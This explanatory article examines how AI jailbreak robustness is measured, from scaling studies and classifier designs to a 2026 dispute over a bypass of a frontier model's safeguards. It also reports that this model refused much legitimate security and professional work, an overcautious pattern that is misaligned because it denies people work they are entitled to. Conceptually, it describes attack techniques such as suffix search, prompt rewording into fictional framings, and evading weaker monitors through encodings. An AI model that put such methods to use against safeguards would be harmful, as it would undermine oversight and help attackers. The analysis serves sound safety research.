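On average, the curves explain about 60% of the variation in success rates. They fit less well for o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length before answering, as leading models now usually do. The paper first appeared as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), and the February 2026 revision changed "laws" to "trends", a word that suits the evidence better.

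An exam score is also a crude measure of an attacker. Success rates correlated with scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, and Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and control how persuasive their models are. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that training a model specifically to persuade people about politics increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did, and that small open models trained this way could rival much bigger ones. If the same is true of persuading other models, an attacker could be far more dangerous than one would expect from its exam score.

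Panfilov and colleagues also suggest that attackers of fixed capability, such as humans, may become ineffective against future models. That hasn't happened yet. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, people broke every model, though only 0.3% of attempts worked against the most resistant one.

### Larger targets

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a FAR.AI study, tested whether size alone makes a model harder to attack. It used two open model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam, because even tiny models do these well and attacks on them can be scored without a judge. Each attack added a string of text to the input and succeeded if the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

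Larger models were often, but not always, harder to fool. When the models classified film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the models compared the lengths of two words.

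In one test that did use harmful requests, each larger Qwen2.5 chat model resisted attacks better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models, unlike the classifiers, had gone through safety training, and because larger models learn more from each training example.

They then gave the classifiers adversarial training, and five rounds cut the success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. To compare the two sides' costs, they calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, *A*, after the developer has spent an amount *D* on adversarial training. The relationship was roughly

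A ∝ Dˢ, with s < 1.

If *s* were 0.7, for example, a developer who used ten times as much compute would force the attacker to use only five times as much. At every model size tested, the attacker could keep up with a proportionally smaller increase in compute. But the curves for larger models started higher, and if that continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. This prediction is a long extrapolation from spam filters with at most 12 billion parameters.

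Size also affected how well the protection carried over to different attacks. The training used strings at the end of the input. When the attacker put the string nine tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones lost much of it. When the string came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted. The same safety training may therefore protect a more capable target better, but only against attacks fairly similar to those used in training.

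### Counting the attacker's computation

Howe and colleagues point out that larger models always take more raw computation to attack, because each query takes more computation to run. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness by raw computation. Unlike FAR.AI's dollar estimates, a count of arithmetic operations does not change with a provider's prices.

Running a model once takes about 2·N·L operations, where *N* is its number of parameters and *L* is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 4 billion parameters and a 100-token input therefore needs 0.8 trillion operations. One step of GCG, the automated search for added characters, tries 128 candidate strings and also calculates gradients, so it takes about 131 times as many operations, or 105 trillion. For PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, the total also includes the operations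 needed to run that model. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations over successive steps, average them over all requests, and record the average at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. A higher figure means a more robust model.

They compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training by reinforcement learning. The attacks had at most ten steps on each of 200 HarmBench requests:

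| Attack | Cost of breaking half the requests, in trillions of operations | Requests broken within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 21.2 → 24.5 | 86% → 83% |
| PAIR | 31.3 → 44.8 | 98% → 75% |
| GCG | half never reached → 189.0 | 36% → 67% |

The safety training helped a little against templates and more against PAIR, but it made GCG much more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training, which used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, and GCG, which finds strings of characters that hardly resemble language. That explains why the training might not have helped against GCG, but not really why it made GCG more successful. The judge, a single 8-billion-parameter model, may also have made different mistakes on the two versions' answers.

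Later training can also undo earlier gains. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers published the versions from each stage of training. Fixed templates broke 50% of requests after the model had learned to imitate good answers, 67% after training on people's preferences between answers, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The computation needed to break half the requests fell from 52.4 to 25.7 trillion operations from the first stage to the last. A robustness figure measured after the first stage would therefore not apply to the final model.

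The metric is less helpful for comparing models of different sizes. GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5-billion version. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes roughly 15 times as much computation, and the attacker needed perhaps a third more steps. The computation for templates rose only 2.8-fold, and they still succeeded on 94% of requests. Also, an attacker who uses a hosted model doesn't do this computation himself and pays whatever the provider charges.

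All of these costs are tiny in absolute terms. The slowest GCG runs took about ten hours on one chip for 200 requests, or three minutes per request. The safety training raised PAIR's cost by 43%, which would not deter an attacker. The experiment is better evidence that a safety gain against one attack can hide a loss against another. It tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Longer reasoning

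Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer without retraining them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. They gave the models no special training against the attacks and no warning about them.

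Many of the tests did not involve harm. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions. The correct behaviour was clear in these tests, and the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero when the model reasoned for long enough. A longer or more persistent attack raised it again, so the outcome depended on how much computation each side used.

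Longer reasoning had mixed results on harmful requests. The researchers applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 requests and, for each request, averaged the scores of the worst tenth of the answers. This score improved almost steadily with longer reasoning. They also tried an attacking model that had up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. They found little sign that reasoning helped against this attacker, which usually succeeded within a few attempts.

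Zaremba and colleagues blame the grading more than the model. The attacker usually removed the harmful intent and asked a neutral question, which OpenAI's policy allowed the model to answer. The judge then compared the answer with the original request and counted it as a success. If they are right, many of these answers weren't harmful compliance under OpenAI's rules. The attacker still got information relevant to the original request, though, and more reasoning about the policy can't fix that because the policy itself allows the answers.

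The most realistic test used 40 human red-teamers, who attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They looked for 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels:

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
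| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

From the lowest level to the highest, the number of attempts about doubled and the share of reused prompts that worked about halved. With only 20 successes per level, the true increase in attempts could plausibly be from 1.1-fold to almost fourfold, and the middle levels are indistinguishable. The gain is real but much smaller than the near-total protection on arithmetic.

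In another exception, o1-mini with very little reasoning sometimes resisted an attack because it couldn't follow the attacker's pattern. A bit more reasoning made the attack more successful, and further reasoning then defeated it. An attacker can also try to make the model think less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Zaremba and colleagues note that a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning.

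*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the benefit varies so much because reasoning helps a model apply its instructions to an attack only if the attack resembles material the model has trained on. On this account, extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, for instance through adversarial training. Less robust models also benefit if the attacker can change the input only slightly.

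Nobody seems to have repeated the five-level experiment with human attackers on a 2026 model. The closest recent result is from Cisco, which found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved the success rate of attacks in conversations. Attackers can use reasoning models too, so a gain measured against an attacker that doesn't reason may shrink for the same reason as in Panfilov and colleagues' experiment.

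### Expert time

The best-known evidence that real products have become harder to break comes from the UK AI Security Institute. According to its report, the time needed to produce a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between tests six months apart. An expert broke the first system by finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the second system required a new attack. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

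The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The institute itself refers only to two leading systems and doesn't name them or say that they came from the same developer, so the figure may compare one company's weak safeguards with another's strong ones.

The 42-fold difference also comes from a single measurement of each system. If the time to find a jailbreak varied randomly, like the wait for a rare event, the true ratio could be anywhere from just above 1 to about 1,600. Experts search more systematically than that, and a known attack worked on the first system, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. Still, Davies himself calls expert time a "pretty rough metric".

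Expert time varies almost as much within one model. Davies reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold difference. Recent models from different companies took experts between about 30 minutes and 5 hours. Expert time also depends on the expert's tools, so a better attacking model could shorten it even if the target stayed the same.

Davies attributes the improvement mainly to deliberate investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers, and not to smarter models. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public contest succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, with a correlation of about 0.31.

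Two things could explain the apparent conflict with Panfilov and colleagues' finding that attacks fail once the target is much more capable than the attacker. The contest's attackers were people, and the models may not have been much better than them at manipulation. Differences between companies' safeguards could also easily hide an effect of capability. The institute also warns that greater capability can create a new weakness. If a model can read a language or encoding that the weaker model monitoring it cannot, an attacker can use it to get past the monitor. A developer who upgrades the main model without upgrading the monitor could therefore make the product easier to attack.

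### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues argued that some safety tests mostly measure general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in a model as progress on safety. To test this, they gave many models a range of capability tests and combined each model's results into one score, using a statistical method that finds the single scale along which the models differ most. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. The match was close for a number of well-known safety tests.

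Jailbreak tests may be an exception, although later papers disagree about what Ren and colleagues found. Zaremba and colleagues cite a negative correlation between robustness to jailbreaks and the computation used in training, while Panfilov and colleagues describe the correlation as positive. The sign is easy to confuse because some jailbreak tests measure how often attacks succeed and others measure how often models resist. If the correlation is negative, a developer can't improve a jailbreak score just by building a more capable model.

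A safety score can be valid even if it closely tracks capability. Better reasoning made o1-preview harder for people to jailbreak, and users are just as protected when a gain like this comes from general progress. A correlation between capability and safety across companies also doesn't show that one causes the other, since the richest developers can afford both the most capable models and the most safety work. The source of a gain matters more when predicting whether it will last. A target that is safer only because it is more capable than the models attacking it may lose that advantage when attackers get access to equally capable ones. A classifier built for a particular danger doesn't depend on that capability gap in the same way, though attackers may find other ways around it.

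The institute's GPQA comparison, which covers models released up to October 2025, is the closest thing to a later replication for jailbreaks. There is no comparable correlation for 2026 models, only individual cases. For example, FAR.AI easily jailbroke Kimi K3.1 Pro, although the model was much better at hacking than its predecessor.

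## Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers and the June 2026 shutdown

A safety classifier can stop an exchange even when the main model would have complied. Anthropic protects its most capable public models with such classifiers. In June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to the model because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about how much harm the technique could do, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

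### A model that declines and a product that blocks

When a model refuses, the refusal is part of its own answer. Training has made it likely to decline certain requests, and a jailbreak makes it less likely to do so. A classifier reads the request or the answer separately and ends the exchange if it detects something forbidden, whatever the model would have written. For a product with one classifier before the model and one after it, the chance of a harmful answer is

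i · m · o,

where *i* is the chance that the first classifier lets the request through, *m* is the chance that the model then complies, and *o* is the chance that the second classifier lets the answer through.

Suppose a jailbreak makes the model comply 80% of the time, the first classifier misses 20% of these requests, and the second misses 10% of the harmful answers. With both classifiers in place, the jailbreak succeeds 1.6% of the time. Most of that protection comes from the classifiers, so anyone who reached the model without them would succeed 80% of the time. The three rates must all be measured on the same attack, because a disguise that gets a request past the first classifier may also help the answer get past the second.

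Within days of Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced a successful attack on the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which it called a weakness of nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

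By that standard, an attack counts as a jailbreak only if it yields meaningful help with something very dangerous. Most of the tests described so far use a lower threshold. So the successful attacks on Fable 5 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, for example, are compatible with Anthropic's claim that its main safeguards held.

Another model could answer requests that Fable 5's classifiers flagged. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's own apps automatically passed these requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Through the API, a flagged request produced no answer unless the tester had turned on the same fallback.

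On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions its classifiers flagged, and 55.56% when each flagged question counted as a failure. Safety results also depend on whether a test measures the model alone, the model with its classifiers, or the whole product with its fallback. A reduction in harmful compliance for one of these may not apply to the others.

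### Anthropic's classifiers before Fable 5

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The researchers began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the system should allow and block. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is allowed and purifying restricted chemicals is blocked. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreaks, then trained two classifiers on the full set. To cover a new danger, they could edit the constitution and generate new examples.

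One classifier reads the user's input. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If *p(t)* is that estimate after *t* tokens, the system stops the answer as soon as

p(t) > τ,

where *τ* is a threshold that the developer chooses. The user may already have seen the beginning of the answer, so the system needs to stop quickly.

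Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report that at first seemed to have done so had exploited a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

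The prototype refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation and was aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it automatically on jailbreaks kept out of its training. The share of attempts that the system didn't refuse fell from 86% without classifiers to less than 5% with them, a reduction of at least 94%. Refusals of real traffic on Claude's website rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation.

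The 3,000 hours of testing and the low overhead belong to different versions, so neither test shows that a single system was both very robust and low in overhead. A public challenge in February 2025 came closer to testing both. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on a version that rarely refused harmless requests. Four of them got past all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. So a system that blocks more than 95% of held-out attacks in an automated test can still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak.

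*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, January 2026) introduced the next generation of classifiers. It replaced the separate check on answers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the request and answer together. This helps when an answer looks harmless by itself. To reduce computation, a light classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computation. The light classifier uses *probes*, small programs that detect signs of dangerous content in the model's internal activity. The final system used a fortieth of the computation of the basic exchange classifier and refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks by people, nobody found a universal jailbreak.

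### Fable 5's safety margin

Fable 5 needed stronger protection because it shares its weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts. A universal jailbreak for hacking would therefore give any Fable 5 user much of the capability that Anthropic had restricted to those organisations.

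Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are routine for professional testers but would give attackers too much help. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Benign uses include analysing existing malware and debugging. The classifiers are meant to block the first two categories, but they also block many requests in the third and some in the fourth, because Anthropic sets them to stop requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this buffer the *safety margin* and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

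To see what the margin does, suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score. Harmless cybersecurity requests average 0, harmful ones average 3, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A jailbreak disguises harmful requests and lowers their scores by 1.

| Threshold for blocking | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmful requests missed with the jailbreak |
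|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 (narrow margin) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% |
| Above 1 (wide margin) | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

The wide margin reduces the jailbreak's success from 50% to 15.9% but blocks about seven times as many harmless requests. The classifier's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones is unchanged, so a developer could report a large fall in attack success without improving the classifier.

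A wide margin also creates more bypasses to find. If the classifier blocks a harmless request and a user rewords it so that it passes, the user has bypassed a safeguard without getting harmful help. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. A test that counts every bypass would count all three the same way.

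### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It had put Fable 5 through 1,000 hours of internal and external attacks without finding a universal jailbreak, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers, found a narrower way around the safeguards, and the US government learned of it that week.

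On Friday 12 June the government placed both models under export controls, which barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The following Monday, dozens of security experts published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepts that such controls may sometimes be justified, but he criticised the lack of clear rules and questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision.

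On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

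### Three accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's version the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Sacks said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He argued that it is hard not to call a bypass serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

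The news outlet Semafor, citing an unnamed source, reported that the White House also acted because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

Anthropic argues that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable 5's demonstration. It concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin, and it disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justifies recalling a widely used model.

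Katie Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security, created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the researchers' paper privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she seems to be the only outside expert who has read the paper.

According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request. They then used a different approach, with several manual steps, to obtain scripts that test whether repairs work. Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and in her view no developer can remove that ability without making the model worse at defence.

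Anthropic describes code that demonstrates an exploit, while Moussouris describes scripts that test repairs. Both may be describing the same code, since a convincing test of a repair often has to trigger the original flaw. Her account is detailed and she had read the paper, but Anthropic chose who could see it.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that Amazon's results were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the technique. Planted flaws and flaws that are already public may be fairly easy to find, and a test that every model passes can't show whether the technique could unlock Mythos-level abilities. Testing that would require applying the technique to software whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find, and Anthropic has published no such result. Sacks's argument is about what the guardrails protect, but it doesn't show that the technique gave access to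 any of it.

The open letter's signatories write that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which would make even a complete bypass less alarming. Anthropic claims unique abilities for Mythos 5, so its defence of Fable 5 depends on the bypass having been narrow.

### What the 99% figure shows

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic. The company says the exceptions may yield information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It didn't publish the number of attempts behind the 99% figure. Even if every attempt were blocked, it would take 299 attempts to show with 95% confidence that the true blocking rate is at least 99%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05.

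If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 tries, though repeated blocks might draw attention to the account.

The more important limit is that the figure is about one known technique. Anthropic trained the classifier to block the behaviour in the report and then measured how well it blocked that behaviour. Suppose the classifier blocks 99% of attempts with the original technique but only 70% of attempts with new variations on it. An attacker who tries ten independent variations would then succeed at least once with probability

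1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

The 70% is invented, and the real rate could be much higher. Anthropic says the classifier targets the behaviour, which is a better basis for stopping variants than memorised wording, but the published figure doesn't measure whether it stops them. The 2025 result of over 95% is lower but more informative about new attacks, because Sharma and colleagues kept the test jailbreaks out of training. In a similar test for Fable 5, skilled attackers who know about the repair would try to obtain the same behaviour in some other way, and testers would record how long they take.

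Some outside evidence covers the safeguards as a whole. In a later search, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) states that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post attributes only the general judgement to CAISI. Because that judgement also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon had already bypassed, it is weak evidence of how much the new classifier improved them.

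Anthropic said that it would send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that it had found able to identify the same vulnerabilities. This fallback makes sense if the aim is to restrict abilities that only Fable 5 has. But if Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, a 99% reduction in the technique's success against Fable 5 could be a far smaller reduction in what users get from the product. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right that the original answers were harmless, the 99% figure reflects little if any reduction in harmful compliance.

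The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how often. So few coding requests are attacks that even at a low rate, false alarms could easily outnumber real attacks, as they could in OpenAI's search for rare signs of psychosis.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this mainly hurts organisations too small to get access to Mythos, while attackers turn to other models. Fable 5 blocked a lot of legitimate work even before the change. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that it refused about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and nearly all of Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity. These tests contain far more technical material than ordinary use, so the rates don't apply to most customers, but they suggest that much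 of the burden falls on security specialists and scientists.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of any agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in its post of 30 June it proposed four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has, including weaker models.
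- *Breadth* is the number of different offensive tasks on which the technique works.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

Here are two invented jailbreaks, each tested on the same 200 cybersecurity requests that the classifiers should block:

| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
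|---|---|---|
| Requests on which it works | 20 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Capability gain | None, because free scanners find the same flaws | Large enough to speed up experts |
| Breadth | One type of flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Works on the first try | Takes a skilled user several days |
| Discoverability | Already online | Known only to one researcher |

Jailbreaks A and B both have an attack success rate of 10%. Jailbreak A is more convenient in every way but gives an attacker nothing. Jailbreak B could contribute to a serious attack. It would become more dangerous if the researcher posted it online, but its success rate in the test would stay at 10%.

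A few days later, Anthropic turned the criteria into a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores each criterion and adds the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, as jailbreak A would be. The assessor may raise the level, for instance if the technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

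Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives Anthropic's examples of the two extremes of the CJS scale. A public prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless example of a database attack from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Adding the scores looks odd at first, because a jailbreak's danger seems closer to a product: great power matters little if nobody can obtain the technique. But Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the last. If every point stands for multiplying the danger by some factor *r*, adding points is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities:

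r^(G + B + W + D) = r^G · r^B · r^W · r^D,

with *G*, *B*, *W* and *D* for the four scores. The harder assumption to defend is that a point means the same on every criterion. Suppose that each runs from 0 to 4. A public, easy and broad technique with a slight capability gain would get 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, and a secret, difficult one that gives expert-level help with many tasks would get 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9. An assessor who thought the second was worse could raise its rating.

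Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been very serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. As freely available models improve, jailbreaks of leading models may therefore receive lower ratings even if no developer improves its safeguards.

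The same narrow bypass could rate much higher in another field. In August, Anthropic said its biology classifier was strict because Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities that Anthropic believes they could not find elsewhere.

### Developers grading their own failures

On this scale, Amazon's technique would presumably rate CJS-0, since Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could do the same. The company whose product had failed would then give the decisive score. In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave object in general to developers rating attacks on their own models. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks, so they have a reason to rate a successful attack as minor, and they often use criteria that outsiders can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome Anthropic's scale because it is public. They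 also want independent experts to hear appeals, and developers to publish how often they overrule those experts. In the longer term, they propose an outside clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and alert every affected company, as a centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done for software flaws since 1988.

Resilient Cyber raises the same concern about a scale owned by the companies it rates, and would prefer an independent standards body. The newsletter's author is a founding member of a rival scoring project run by one such body. He also points out that the four criteria leave out where the model is running, although the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

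Anthropic's draft partly answers the first objection. The rule against lowering a calculated score limits the company's discretion, but not in how it scores each criterion. Anthropic has also promised to share significant jailbreaks and new safeguards with the government for independent testing. Its new reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't require a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with the company. Outsiders can therefore challenge a rating in public. Anthropic's programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks still forbids disclosure without permission.

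Developers have information that an outside assessor would lack, such as usage logs and access to models without safeguards. That is a good reason to involve them in the grading, but not to let them decide the final grade.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that it covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, describes the Forum as an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic's competitors may be quicker than Anthropic to question a lenient rating of an Anthropic model, but all six members would have an interest in a scale that treats most jailbreaks as minor.

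## Reworded safety prompts and models that recognise tests

Most of the failures described so far required a person or program trying to get past a safeguard. A measured reduction in harmful compliance can also fail to predict behaviour when no skilled attacker is involved. People may word their requests differently from the test or ask about other subjects, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

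### Taking out the trigger words

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined HarmBench and AdvBench, a similar public set, because many other tests borrow from them. Many of the prompts name a crime outright or add that the user wants to avoid getting caught. Golchin and Wetter call such expressions "triggering cues" and argue that real attackers rarely use them. They support this with earlier writing on computer security, not with records of real requests.

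More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the set, so a model that refuses one request may get credit for it several times. Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of near-duplicates, which left 207.

They then had GPT-5.1 rewrite every prompt. It replaced the conspicuous words with neutral ones and moved the request into a fictional setting, with instructions to keep the harmful aim and all the relevant details. Ten models answered both versions. These are the average attack success rates, including those for StrongREJECT, a set of requests from the same project as the judge of that name:

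| Test set | Prompts | Original wording | Reworded once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

Golchin and Wetter developed the method on the first two sets, so the StrongREJECT results show that it also works on prompts they didn't design it for. Claude Sonnet 4's rate there rose from 1.0% to 74.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.35% to 86.1%. When the rewriting model was given its failed versions and allowed to try again, the success rate reached at least 90% for every model within four further rounds.

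The rewording also changed which models looked safest. On HarmBench's original prompts, Grok 4 failed 36% of the time and GPT-4o 0.5%. If one company had released GPT-4o as the successor to Grok 4, it could have reported a 99% reduction in failures. On the reworded prompts, GPT-4o failed more often than Grok 4 (89% against 80%). Across the ten models, the rank correlation between failure rates on the original and reworded prompts is −0.11 on HarmBench, 0.20 on AdvBench and 0.42 on StrongREJECT, far below the 0.93 that FAR.AI found between its two searches. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and their rates on the reworded prompts are close together, but results on the original prompts were clearly a poor predictor of how the models ranked on the reworded ones.

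Rewriting can change what a request means, so the judge, also GPT-5.1, received a description of the original aim and had to rate an answer as safer if it no longer served that aim. A reworded prompt, unlike an original one, counted as a success only if the answer's details were also usable in the real world. On 100 answers, the judge agreed with the majority of three experts 90% of the time about harm and 94% about practicality. The experts agreed with one another 82% of the time about harm and 77% about practicality.

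These checks make it unlikely that most of the successes were harmless answers. However, the prompts combined neutral words with a fictional setting, which is itself a familiar kind of jailbreak, so the rates don't show how often a plainly worded request without trigger words would succeed. Some developers' rules may also allow answers about a fictional world, much as OpenAI's policy allowed many of the neutral questions in Zaremba and colleagues' tests.

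### How a model learns the look of a test

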